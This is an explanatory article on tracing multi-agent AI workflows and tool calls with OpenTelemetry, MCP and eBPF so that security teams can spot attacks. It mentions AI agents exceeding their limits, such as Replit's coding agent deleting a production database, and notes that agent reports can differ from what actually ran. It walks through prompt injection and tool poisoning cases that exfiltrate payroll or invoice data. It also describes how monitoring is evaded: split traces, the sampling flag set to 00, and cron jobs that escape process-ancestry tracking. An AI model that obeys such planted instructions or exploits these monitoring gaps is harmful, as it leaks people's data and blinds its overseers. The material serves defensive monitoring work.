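# Tracing multi-agent workflows and tool calls to find security problems and unusual access

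## Agents, tool calls and the records they leave

Tracing records what a software system does in response to a single request. Each program that handles part of the request logs what it did and when, and a shared identifier links these entries into one record, called a trace. Engineers developed the technique to find the slow or faulty part of a large web service. Developers now also use it for AI agents, and security teams search the traces for attacks and unusual access.

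An agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action, often by calling tools, until a task is done. Without tools, a model can only suggest steps. The user has to carry them out one by one, for example by opening the calendar, creating the ticket and sending the email (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). With a tool call, the model produces a structured request that names a function and gives its arguments, and the surrounding program runs the function and returns the result to the model.

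Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, put this formally. At step *t* the agent has a history *h*ₜ = (*a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁), where each *a* is an action, such as a tool call, and each *o* is what came back. The next action is

*a*ₜ = π(*h*ₜ, *G*, *T*),

where *G* is the objective, *T* the set of available tools, and π the agent's policy, the rule that turns all of this into a choice. Tool results sit in the same history as everything else the model works from. Text inside a result can therefore change what the agent does next, and most of the attacks described further on depend on this.

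Developers can connect a model to each service by hand, but this becomes impractical as models and tools multiply. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a common interface. MCP has three parts: a host, which is the application the user runs; clients inside the host; and servers, which offer tools. Servers publish each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of its inputs, which the model reads when deciding what to call. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits, four times the level at the start of the year.

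A tool call is small. The sample that the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers published with the July 2026 version consists of the method `tools/call`, the tool name `search` and one argument, a query for "otters". As of that version, the method and tool name travel in the headers of the web request, so a gateway between agent and server can read them without opening the body. The arguments stay in the body, so a gateway that logs only headers will record that an agent called `search` but not what it searched for. The new version also removed the protocol's own session identifier, which used to link one client's calls to a server. An application that needs continuity can issue a handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument in later calls.

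In a multi-agent workflow, several agents divide a task, usually with one of them assigning the work. In the invented example used from here on, a manager asks a coordinator agent for a report on a supplier and attaches a document that the supplier sent. The coordinator has a data agent get the figures with the tool `query_database` and a template agent draft the layout. A delivery agent then combines the two, calls `generate_pdf`, and sends the result with `email_report`. Each hand-over is a delegation, in which one principal (the user, agent or service in whose name a program acts) lets another act for it. The manager delegates to the coordinator, and the coordinator delegates to the other three, so the agent that emails the report outside the company is two delegations away from the manager who requested it.

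### Logs, metrics and traces

Software leaves three common kinds of record, which OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* calls signals. A log is a list of separate events, such as a database server's record that a certain account read the supplier table at 10:02. A metric is a number measured over time, such as emails sent per hour or the average duration of a query. A trace follows one request through every program that worked on it. It consists of spans, which are timed steps that each point to the step that caused it. The database log can show that somebody read the supplier table, and the mail server's log can show that somebody sent a PDF, but only the trace connects the two events to each other and to the manager's request.

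The need for that connection predates agents. *X-Trace* (Fonseca, Porter and colleagues, 2007) uses Wikipedia as its example. In June 2006 the site ran on 33 web caches, 4 load balancers, 105 web servers and 14 database servers at three sites. If an editor saved a page and then saw the old version, any of several caches could be at fault, and administrators had no common way to tell which logs to read or which entries belonged together. X-Trace put a task identifier in the original request, and every network layer and follow-on request copied it. Google's Dapper did this with low enough overhead to run all the time. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) explains that Google added the recording code to a few shared libraries that nearly all its programs used, and kept only a sample of requests; one in thousands was enough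 for many purposes. Sigelman later co-created OpenTelemetry, a vendor-neutral standard for all three signals, formed in 2019 from two rival projects. In May 2026 the project's host foundation declared it ready for widespread production use (CNCF, *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation*, 2026).

To protect private data, Dapper recorded the names of the procedures that programs called on one another, but not the data inside the calls. The traces still had unplanned security uses. Google used them to check whether programs applied the required authentication and encryption, and they could also reveal a program with sensitive data exchanging calls with an unauthorized one. When a program's calls follow from its code, a record of which programs called one another provides much of the information needed to find such problems.

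Tracing methods built for conventional services fit agents less well because agents choose their steps at run time. Developers of a conventional service decide in advance which programs may call which. Wong and Chen (2026) observe in *ExecWeave* that a single request to agentic software may lead the system to pick tools, delegate to other agents, issue shell commands, edit a code repository and contact outside services. Two runs of the same request can take different paths, so engineers have no fixed plan to compare them with. Sampling one request in thousands is also less suitable for security, because it will show where a service is usually slow but will almost certainly miss the one run that an attacker hijacked. Fonseca and colleagues arranged each task as a tree, but conceded that a tree cannot naturally represent requests that merge at one point, as they do when the delivery agent takes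 in the data and the layout.

An agent's report can also differ from what the machine does. Wong and Chen point out that a shell command in an agent's trace does not prove that the corresponding process ran. OpenTelemetry lists agentic workflows among the new workloads that need better coverage and describes its conventions for generative AI as still emerging.

### What people search the traces for

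The usual vocabulary for these risks comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. It published the Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025) on 9 December 2025, and more than 100 experts and practitioners helped to write it. The explanations in the table follow *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by one of the list's leaders. The list's announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), gives a real incident or demonstrated exploit for each of six categories. For the other four (ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 and ASI09), the table gives illustrative scenarios.

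| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Text under an attacker's control changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak: a hidden prompt in an email made Microsoft's Copilot leak data |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent puts a legitimate tool to harmful use | Amazon's assistant Q produced destructive output |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with more authority than its task needs | A powerful access token leaks to a lesser agent |
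| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Tools, servers or agents loaded at run time carry malicious content | An exploit of GitHub's MCP server |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | AutoGPT ran commands that it found on an attacker's web page |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False material in the agent's memory steers later tasks | An attack on the memory of Google's Gemini |
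| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents | A fake agent with a copied description receives privileged instructions |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through linked agents | A false alarm sets off automatic shutdowns |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve harmful actions because the agent sounds convincing | A clerk approves a fraudulent payment that an agent called verified |
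| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose | Replit's coding agent deleted a production database |

Five problems recur in work on traces, and they do not correspond exactly to the ten categories. One is indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool's result. It is the most common way to hijack an agent's goal. Sotiropoulos describes a variant of EchoLeak in which the attacker sends an email containing a request to reply with the whole conversation and its earlier attachments. The attack takes effect only when an employee asks Copilot to summarise the thread. The agent then reads the planted request along with the other messages, and its task changes from summarising the thread to compiling and sending its contents. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, a manipulated observation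 *o*\* has entered the history, and the policy treats it like any other observation.

In tool poisoning, a tool's description or output contains a hidden instruction that misleads the agent. Microsoft has described how such an attack would work in a finance department, based on a technique that the security firm Invariant Labs disclosed in April 2025. The department's agent uses an outside Model Context Protocol (MCP) server to check suppliers' bank details. The server's developer updates the tool, keeping its name and summary but adding an instruction to its description. The instruction tells the agent to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to its next call, supposedly as a fraud check. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent collects the invoices and sends the summary to the server, which returns a plausible answer, and the analyst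 notices nothing. The department had approved the tool, the query ran with the analyst's own permissions, and the outgoing call went to a permitted server. MCP requires clients to distrust a tool's annotations, which are optional notes about its behaviour, unless they come from a trusted server. That rule gives no protection here, because the hidden instruction is in the description and the department trusted the server.

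An attacker may also not need to deceive the more powerful agent. In Sotiropoulos's scenario for privilege abuse, a coding assistant holds a token with wide rights over a company's GitHub repositories. During a hand-over, the token leaks into the context of a lower-ranking agent that only coordinates work. The attacker sends that agent a crafted request, and the agent uses the token to make a private repository public or delete it. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. GitHub's records would show a valid token, so an investigator would have to trace it back through the delegation to see that the wrong agent was holding it.

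The remaining two problems can arise without an attacker. In a cascading failure, one agent's error becomes the next agent's input. Sotiropoulos imagines a detection agent that mistakes harmless network traffic for a coordinated attack. Other defence agents accept the alert and isolate networks or shut down services, so the company's own defences cause an outage. Runaway consumption is the endless repetition of calls, which uses up money, computing time or a supplier's goodwill. OWASP's older list for language-model applications has an entry for it, "Unbounded Consumption", but the agentic list has no separate category. Galileo's *OWASP ASI02* places it under tool misuse, where OWASP calls it "loop amplification", and cites a company that shut down its AI ordering system after an agent using authorised tools followed its instructions to an absurd result.

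### The supplier report, with and without an attack

Indirect prompt injection can compromise the supplier report. Suppose someone has added white text on a white page to the attached document, with instructions to include payroll data "for reconciliation" and send the finished report to an outside address. The coordinator reads the document as part of the request and passes both instructions to the other agents. The data agent's database account can read the payroll table as well as the supplier table, and the delivery agent is allowed to send mail to anyone.

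| Step | Harmless run | Attacked run |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the coordinator | Supplier report, with a clean document | Supplier report, with a poisoned document |
| `query_database`, arguments | Read the supplier table | Read the payroll table |
| `query_database`, result | Suppliers, orders and prices | Employees and salaries |
| Template agent | Drafts the layout | Drafts the layout |
| `generate_pdf`, arguments | Layout and supplier data | Layout and payroll data |
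| `email_report`, arguments | The manager's address | An address outside the company |
| `email_report`, result | Sent | Sent |

Both runs use the same tools in the same order, and every call succeeds. The calls differ only in their arguments and results. A Dapper-style record with names and times but no contents would look the same for both runs, apart from chance differences in duration. The log of a gateway that reads only MCP headers would too.

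Liu and colleagues use this distinction to define a normal run. It must be structurally consistent, with tools called in an order seen in earlier runs, and semantically coherent, with contents that make sense for the task. In their example, an agent directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up the symptoms, analyses the patient's description and then recommends a department, which is a familiar order. The run is still abnormal if the patient complained of foot pain and the agent recommends ear, nose and throat. The attacked supplier run is also structurally consistent but not semantically coherent.

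Recording the arguments reveals the payroll table and the outside address, but not whether the run was an attack. A personnel director could ask the same agents to send a salary report to the company's external accountants, and the three tool calls would be almost identical to those in the attacked run. To tell the two apart, an investigator has to know who made the request, what that person was entitled to see, and whether the outside address came from the person or from the document.

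## How separate steps are recorded as one trace

In the supplier report, the coordinator, the data agent and the mail tool may run on different machines, and each program records only its own steps. The code that does this recording is called instrumentation, and some of it comes in ready-made libraries. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) shows a Python program that records its calls to OpenAI's models once its developer switches on a library with a single line of code. Libraries do not cover every tool, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* encourage developers to instrument the rest by hand.

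Just before the data agent calls `query_database`, the instrumentation opens a span. It generates an identifier for the span, copies in the identifiers of the trace and the parent step, and records the start time. It also attaches any attributes already available, such as the tool's name. After the query runs, the instrumentation adds an error type if the call failed, records the end time and closes the span. An exporter in the same program gathers closed spans into batches and sends them to a collector, a separate program that receives spans from many sources and can filter, redact or drop them. The collector sends the remaining spans to a store, which groups them by trace identifier and uses the parent identifiers to arrange each group as a tree.

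Exporters normally send a span only after it closes. If the data agent crashes during the query, the open span is lost, and any finished steps beneath it reach the store without their parent. Each machine records times with its own clock, so a step can appear to start slightly before the step on another machine that caused it.

### Spans for workflows, agents, models and tools

Spans from different programs are hard to search together unless the programs use the same names for the same data. OpenObserve's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions practical guide* gives the example of two engineers and a framework that record the same model under `model`, `llm_model_name` and `openai.request.model`. OpenTelemetry formed a working group in April 2024 to agree on common names for calls to language models, and later extended the work to agents, tools and the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

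| Span name | Step | Main attributes |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_workflow` and the workflow's name | A coordinated process, usually with several agents | Workflow name |
| `invoke_agent` and the agent's name | One agent's work on a task | Agent name, identifier and version; conversation identifier |
| `chat` and the model's name | One call to a model | Provider; model requested and model that answered; tokens in and out; reason for stopping |
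| `execute_tool` and the tool's name | One tool call | Tool name, type and description; call identifier; error type |
| `tools/call` and the tool's name | A tool call as an MCP client or server records it | MCP method; protocol version; request identifier |

Each span also has a kind. `CLIENT` marks a request to another program, `SERVER` the handling of that request, and `INTERNAL` work inside one process. An agent that runs as a remote service therefore gets a `CLIENT` span, while one that a local framework runs gets an `INTERNAL` span. An investigator can use the kind to find where data left a process.

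Frameworks differ in which spans they produce. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* reserve `invoke_workflow` for frameworks that can reliably distinguish a workflow from an agent. CrewAI can, because a "crew" is defined separately from the agents in it. In ADK, Google's agent framework, the coordinator is itself an agent, so it appears as `invoke_agent`. A search for workflow spans would therefore find the supplier report if a company had built it in CrewAI, but not if it had used ADK.

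Tool descriptions are useful for security. OpenTelemetry recommends recording a tool's description whenever it is available and does not class it as sensitive. In the finance-department attack that Microsoft described, the supplier hid its instruction in the tool description, so a team that compared recorded descriptions from day to day could notice the change without capturing any prompts. However, the record covers only tools that the agent called. The model reads the descriptions of all its available tools, so a poisoned one can influence it even if the agent never calls that tool. Instrumentation leaves out the full list of available tools by default because of its size.

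None of the listed attributes for agent and tool spans identifies the user the agent is acting for. The attributes identify the data agent but not the manager who asked for the report. A developer who wants the trace to identify the user has to add that information.

With these names, the harmless supplier report produces the following spans. The letters stand in for span identifiers, and the table omits the delivery agent's brief model calls.

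| Span | Parent | Name | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | `invoke_workflow supplier_report` | 0–20 |
| B | A | `invoke_agent coordinator` | 0–20 |
| C | B | `chat`, planning call | 0–3 |
| D | B | `invoke_agent data` | 3–12 |
| E | D | `chat`, choice of query | 3–5 |
| F | D | `execute_tool query_database` | 5–12 |
| G | B | `invoke_agent template` | 3–8 |
| H | B | `invoke_agent delivery` | 12–15 |
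| I | H | `execute_tool generate_pdf` | 12–14 |
| J | H | `execute_tool email_report` | 14–15 |
| K | B | `chat`, closing call | 15–20 |

The data agent and the template agent start together at second 3, so their spans overlap. The steps without child spans add up to 25 seconds of work in a 20-second run.

If `query_database` runs on an MCP server, the server adds its own span beneath F. The client's MCP instrumentation could also record the call that F already covers. Greptime explains that MCP instrumentation avoids counting the call twice by adding its attributes to the existing tool span, if it detects one, instead of opening another.

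### Conventions still in development

OpenTelemetry had not declared any of these conventions stable when Greptime described them in May 2026. Their status was "Development", which means names and structures can still change, and the project had published no date for a stable version. Every release from 1.37 to 1.41 changed them. Version 1.37 replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, version 1.39 introduced the MCP conventions, and version 1.41 added the workflow span and required the name of each tool span to include the tool's name. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to a separate repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found the same label there and no official release as of 21 August.

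Old and new attribute names are both in use. For example, the trade site Business Tech Navigator has a diagram of the conventions with `gen_ai.system` at its root, an attribute that version 1.37 replaced.

Two agents in one workflow can record the same fact under different names, so a search for attacks can miss one of them. This happens because OpenTelemetry, to avoid breaking existing dashboards, tells instrumentation written for version 1.36 or earlier to keep producing the old format until a developer sets the `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` option. A rule that looks for an unapproved model provider under `gen_ai.provider.name` will miss an agent that still records it under `gen_ai.system`, and the empty result will make it look as if no agent used an unapproved provider.

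### Passing the identifier along

The spans in the supplier report form one tree only because every program uses the same trace identifier. Each program has to send the identifier with its calls, a practice known as context propagation. The usual carrier is a short text value called `traceparent`, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, defined. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) gives this example:

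`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `00` | Version of the format |
| `0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c` | Trace identifier, 32 hexadecimal digits, the same throughout the trace |
| `00f067aa0ba902b7` | Identifier of the calling span, 16 hexadecimal digits |
| `01` | Flags; here, that the caller may have recorded its own part of the trace |

Suppose the data agent calls `query_database` on an MCP server. The client opens span F, writes the trace identifier and F's identifier into `traceparent`, and attaches the value to the request. The server reads it and opens a span with the same trace identifier and F as its parent. When the server queries the database, it sends a new `traceparent` that keeps the trace identifier but replaces F's identifier with that of its own span, and the same happens at every later step.

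Two optional fields can accompany `traceparent`. `tracestate` holds data that particular tracing products need. `baggage` holds names and values that the application chooses, so the coordinator could use it to send the manager's user number to every later step, which would fill the gap in the agent conventions. However, the `baggage` format has no signature, so a mail tool that receives the number this way cannot verify which earlier program wrote it or whether it is correct.

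Programs that communicate over the web put these fields in the headers of a request. MCP cannot rely on headers, because a client can also start a server on the same computer and exchange messages with it through standard input and output. MCP therefore puts the fields inside the message, in a part called `_meta`, and OpenObserve notes that this works over both routes. The protocol's maintainers settled the details in SEP-414, a proposal to change the protocol, though several development kits, including the one for C#, already worked this way. The proposal fixed the field names because keys in `_meta` normally have a prefix, and the maintainers feared that some developers would write `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`. A server looking for `traceparent` would then miss the field, and the trace would split.

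The July 2026 specification reserves the `_meta` entries `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` for this purpose. If a message contains them, their values must follow the W3C formats. Clients don't have to send them, and servers don't have to record them or pass them on. However, a server must reject any request whose `_meta` lacks the protocol version or the client's capabilities. The Model Context Protocol change list includes the addition under minor changes, as the documentation of a convention.

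The maintainers' announcement on the Model Context Protocol blog describes a single trace tree that runs from the host application through the client and server to whatever the server calls. This works only if every program on that path takes part. A company that buys a tool server built to the July 2026 specification cannot assume that the server's work will appear in its traces.

The same specification gives a server few other ways to connect related calls. It forbids servers from assuming that two requests belong to the same conversation because they share an open connection, and the protocol no longer has a session identifier of its own. OpenTelemetry's MCP conventions include an attribute for that identifier, but only servers on older versions of the protocol have a value to record in it.

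### How a trace splits

If the coordinator calls the data agent without a `traceparent`, the data agent's instrumentation treats the call as a new request and generates a new trace identifier. Spans D, E and F then form a separate trace, while the coordinator's trace contains the planning, the layout, the PDF and the email. In the attacked run, the payroll query would be in one trace and the message to the outside address in the other, so a rule that matches a sensitive query followed by an outside email in the same trace would not fire.

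A trace often breaks at the tool server. Langfuse's *MCP Tracing*, the documentation of a tracing product, explains that MCP clients and servers produce separate traces by default, and that developers can join them by passing the trace context through `_meta`. It also says that separate traces can be useful when different teams manage the client and the server and want a clear boundary between their records. With separate traces, however, neither team has the full sequence of an attack that crosses that boundary.

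Queues cause a less obvious break in the trace. Within a program, a tracing library usually keeps the current identifiers with the running task. If the coordinator puts a job on a queue and a worker picks it up a minute later, the worker runs in a different task and can't read those identifiers unless the code stored them with the job. Strands Agents' *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation* handles a small version of this problem inside an MCP session. It wraps each item in an object that holds its trace context, so the context stays with the item when one asynchronous part of the program passes it to another.

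Some agent products link the steps themselves. According to Docker's *OpenTelemetry Tracing*, Docker Agent passes on `traceparent` so that MCP calls and hand-overs to sub-agents appear in a single tree, but only if the user starts it with the `--otel` option.

After a trace splits, an investigator has to use other information to join the pieces. The request number in an MCP message is not a reliable key, because the protocol requires it to be unique only among a sender's unanswered requests, so the same number can recur many times in a day. Tool names and times are enough to match a database query to an email if only one supplier report was running, but with ten running at once, several queries may fit the same email.

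### Parallel work and span links

A span can have only one parent. D and G can both have B as their parent, but the tree cannot show their results merging in the PDF, the limit that Fonseca and colleagues conceded. Span I's parent is H, the delivery agent, so the trace shows which agent called `generate_pdf` but not where the PDF's material came from.

OpenTelemetry provides span links for such cases. A link in one span refers to another span that is not its parent, using that span's trace identifier and span identifier. The two spans may belong to different traces. With links from I to F and G, an investigator could start at the emailed PDF and trace the payroll data back to the query. Without them, the investigator would know only that the query ended before the PDF step began.

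Links also suit a worker that takes a batch of jobs from a queue. If the batch contains requests from five users, making one user's trace the parent would put the other four users' requests in the wrong trace, so the worker can open a single span with five links. In both cases a developer has to write code that adds the links, since a general library rarely has information about which earlier results a step used. A link shows only what that code recorded, which may differ from the route the data took.

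### Recording the text of calls

Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, instrumentation should not record prompts, model replies, tool arguments or tool results unless a user asks for them. With these defaults, the attacked supplier report would again look like the harmless one. Token counts might offer a faint clue, because a long payroll table would increase the input to any model call that includes it, but a supplier with an unusually large number of orders could have the same effect.

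OpenTelemetry gives three reasons for leaving text out: the cost of storage, legal requirements, and the need to give different people access to operational data and to users' data. The cost rises quickly because a model receives the conversation so far with each call, and the attribute for a call's input records all of it. In Greptime's example of a support agent, the first model call has 1,523 input tokens and the second has 2,841, of which 1,523 come from the provider's cache of earlier input. If each step adds *m* tokens to a conversation, the inputs of *n* calls contain

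*m*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *mn*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens in total. For 50 steps of 1,000 tokens each, that is 1,275,000 tokens of recorded input for a conversation of only 50,000.

A developer who does want the text can store it on the spans or separately. Storing it on the spans is simple, and OpenTelemetry considers this suitable for testing or for systems with modest volumes and few privacy constraints. However, the text may exceed the store's size limits, and everyone who can open the trace can read it. For larger or more sensitive systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and recording only a reference to it on the span. A company can then let engineers see that `query_database` took seven seconds while allowing only investigators to see what it returned.

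The settings for recording different kinds of text overlap. Tool arguments and results have their own attributes on the tool span, but they also appear in the conversation that the next model call receives. If a privacy team turns off tool results but leaves model inputs on, the salaries that `query_database` returned will still enter the trace with the next call that includes them. A developer can reduce this exposure by recording a few derived facts instead of the text, such as the table's name and whether the recipient's address belongs to the company. Those two facts would be enough to distinguish the attacked supplier report from the harmless one.

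Trace settings can differ even between products from the same company. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can export metrics and events, and optionally traces. Comet's *Observability for Claude Agent SDK with Opik* explains that even when traces are on, Claude Code redacts prompts, tool inputs and outputs, and replies until the user sets further flags. For its Office agents, Anthropic offers what its *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector for Office agents* calls "full audit telemetry". Each user turn produces a tree of spans covering the prompt, the model calls and the tool executions. The customer's own collector receives these spans, so the customer controls how long to keep the data and can feed it into its security monitoring.

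In October 2026 Anthropic extended trace export to its main developer platform. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reported that the public beta covers the Messages API (the interface through which programs call Claude), Claude Managed Agents and the company's developer kits. According to Anthropic's documentation, its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, can send traces, metrics and log events to any store that accepts OpenTelemetry's transfer protocol. The data show which tools an agent called, how long each model request took, how many tokens it used and where failures occurred. Export by the provider can add missing detail, because a customer's own instrumentation may record a long job on the provider's service as a single outgoing call.

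### Deciding which traces to keep

Companies with many runs often keep only a sample of their traces. They can choose which traces to keep when each one starts (head sampling) or after it ends (tail sampling).

In head sampling, the first program decides, usually at random, whether to record the trace, and writes the decision in the last part of `traceparent`. The value `01` means that it is recording the trace, and `00` means that it is not. Later programs that follow the flag don't record or send spans for unselected runs, which keeps overhead low. However, if a tool server always follows the flag, an outside caller can keep the server's spans out of the record by sending `00`.

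Random head sampling treats attacked runs like any others. If a company keeps a share *p* of its runs and an attacker hijacks *k* of them, the chance of keeping at least one attacked run is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* at 1 percent, a single attack has a 99 percent chance of going unrecorded. The chance of recording at least one attack is just under 10 percent after ten attacks and passes 90 percent only after 230. A better rule for deciding at the start cannot help much, because little is known at that point. When span A opens, no agent has yet read the poisoned document. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that a program should supply early enough to guide the decision. For a model call, they include the provider and the requested model, but for a workflow span the only one is the type of operation.

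In tail sampling, every program records and sends all its spans. The collector holds them until the trace appears complete or a timer runs out, then applies rules to the whole trace. It might keep every run that failed or took longer than a minute, plus 1 percent of the rest. This uses more resources, since the programs still have to record and send every span and the collector needs enough memory for all unfinished traces. If a company runs several collectors, it also has to route all the spans of a trace to the same one.

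Tail sampling reliably keeps the trace of a rare attack only if a rule matches it. The attacked supplier report finishes without an error in the usual 20 seconds, so rules about failures and delays would leave its trace with the same 1 percent chance of being kept. A rule that keeps any run with a payroll query and an outside recipient would keep it every time, if the spans record both. The rule would also keep the personnel director's legitimate report to the accountants, but that uses only a little extra storage, so a company can make its rules for keeping traces much looser than its rules for raising alarms.

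Split traces weaken the method because the collector evaluates each piece separately. If the data agent started its own trace, one piece would contain the payroll query and the other the outside email, and neither would satisfy the rule. An agent that works for several hours may also outlast the collector's timer, so the collector decides whether to keep the trace before the suspicious step happens. Rules also can't be written to save evidence of attacks nobody has thought of yet, so an investigator who learns of a new technique in December may find that the collector deleted the relevant traces in October.

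A company can keep the text of a run without keeping its spans. OpenTelemetry lets instrumentation call a developer-supplied function that uploads prompts and replies to separate storage, and recommends calling it whether or not the sampler has selected the span. The function also receives the span, so the developer can store the trace identifier with the text. A company can also do the reverse, keeping the name, times and parent of every span but only a sample of the text, which is much larger. It would then know that a supplier report ran on a certain morning and which agents took part, but for most runs it could not look up who received the email.

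## Matching tool calls to processes, files and network connections

Even a trace with every span and all the text contains only what the agents' software reported. Suppose `generate_pdf` starts a conversion program that someone has altered to also send each document to an outside server. Span I would still show a successful two-second call that returned a PDF. The operating system handles every file the program opens and every connection it makes, so recording activity at that level could reveal the extra transfer. But that record would contain a process number, a file path and a network address, and nothing linking them to the delivery agent or the manager's request.

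Wong and Chen call this separation the semantic-runtime observability gap. A framework can report a file's contents without proof that a process on the machine read the file, and a process can open a connection without any sign of which agent's action led to it. Joining the two records by time alone is unsafe if several agents work at once, if a shell starts other programs, or if one long-running process serves many calls. Wong and Chen argue that a false link can do more damage than a missing one, because it can attribute one agent's actions to another.

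### Recording from inside the kernel

A program has to make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or use the network. On Linux, `openat` opens a file, `execve` runs a program and `connect` opens a network connection. A tool that records system calls can therefore cover programs whose developers never added instrumentation.

Most of the tools described here use eBPF, which *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) describes as a way to load programs into the kernel and run them safely at designated points, called hooks. A hook can be the start of a system call or almost any function in an application. Each time execution reaches the hook, the eBPF program runs and records data in a shared structure that an ordinary program can read. Before the eBPF program can run, a part of the kernel called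 the verifier checks that it will always finish, stays within size limits and accesses only permitted memory. According to *eBPF Documentation*, the verifier is "not a security tool inspecting what the programs are doing", and normally only a privileged process may load an eBPF program. A company that installs such a monitor is therefore trusting it with wide access to the machine.

The text that the agent and the model send each other is usually encrypted before it reaches the kernel, so system calls don't show what it says. A library inside the agent's own process encrypts it. With OpenSSL, a common library, the agent passes outgoing text to `SSL_write` and receives incoming text from `SSL_read`. An eBPF program attached to these functions can copy a request just before encryption and a reply just after decryption, without any change to the agent's code. OpenTelemetry's eBPF project can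 trace calls to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, as well as MCP messages, in this way.

Recording data at the encryption library has proved less dependable than recording system calls. Eunomia's *Reverse Engineering Claude Code's SSL Traffic with eBPF* (February 2026) reports that the standard probe captured nothing after Anthropic changed how it packaged its coding agent, Claude Code. Older versions used a shared encryption library, but the new version was a single file with the library built in and the function names removed. The developers found a public build of the same JavaScript runtime that still had the names, copied the opening bytes of the relevant functions, and searched for those bytes in Claude Code. The distances between the matches were the same in both files, which confirmed the locations. The probe then worked again, but a future build could change the bytes.

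This method does not work for every agent. eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, the documentation of a tool that uses the method, explains that the tool cannot trace the code editor Cursor through eBPF, partly because Cursor's messages use a different format. The tool reads Cursor's own session files instead, so the user must still rely on what Cursor reported.

Recording system calls can also leave gaps. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes Argus, a monitor that passes events out of the kernel through a buffer of limited size. When the buffer is full, Argus drops further events but counts them, so an investigator can tell a quiet period from one in which the monitor was overloaded. Argus also has to follow every process the agent starts, because a tool call often opens a shell, which then starts the program that does the work. Watching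 only the agent's main process would miss most of the operations that matter for security.

### Matching by ancestry, time and arguments

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, combined the two kinds of probe in one tool. It records the agent's traffic with the model and the system calls of the agent's processes, then uses three clues to link them:

- **Process ancestry.** AgentSight builds a tree of every process that descends from the agent and discards events from all other processes while still in the kernel.
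- **Time.** It looks for actions within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model's reply.
- **Arguments.** It compares file names, web addresses and commands in the reply with the arguments of later system calls.

If a model's reply asks for a certain script and a descendant of the agent runs a script of that name 80 milliseconds later, the name, ancestry and timing all link the script to the reply. If the script opens a temporary file a minute later, that is too late to match by timing, and the file name may never have appeared in a reply. Ancestry still connects the file to the agent, but an investigator would have to follow the process tree back to the script to find the reply that started it. Ancestry also can't distinguish between agents that run inside the same process, as sub-agents do in some frameworks.

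Zheng and colleagues tested the method on an indirect prompt injection. They told a coding agent to download and build a C project. The project's README file sent the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt led the agent to read `/etc/passwd`, which lists a Linux machine's user accounts, and send the file to a collection server. The command was disguised as a necessary part of the build. AgentSight captured the chain from the page request to the outgoing transfer and merged 521 events into 37. A second language model reviewed the merged record and gave it a high attack score because the actions did not fit the build task.

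The case shows that the method can reconstruct an attack of this kind, but not how often it succeeds. Zheng and colleagues describe one attack, which they set up themselves, and report no comparison with harmless builds, so the result gives neither a recall nor a false positive rate. They write that the three clues can "definitively establish causal relationships", but they did not check the links against a record of which reply caused which action. A busier machine, with several agents running similar commands within half a second of one another, would be a harder test. Their other two cases, a looping agent and a team of six, mainly concern performance.

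### Labels that follow files and connections

An attacker can evade matching by process ancestry and by time by scheduling the harmful action to run later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who asks an agent to install an hourly job. The agent writes a script and schedules it with cron, the Linux job scheduler. An hour later, when the agent may no longer be running, cron starts a shell, which runs the script and opens a connection that gives the attacker control of the machine. Because the shell descends from cron, a search of the agent's process tree will not find it.

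AgentLoupe handles this by labelling whatever the agent touches. When its probe detects a new prompt in the traffic to a model, it assigns a number to the thread that sent it. The number then spreads by fixed rules.

| Event | Effect on the label |
|---|---|
| A labelled process starts another process | The new process inherits the label |
| A labelled process writes to a file | AgentLoupe stores the label against the file's inode, the kernel's internal record of that file |
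| Another process opens or runs the file | That process takes the file's label |
| A labelled process sends data through a socket, one end of a network connection | AgentLoupe stores the label with the socket, and the receiving process takes it |

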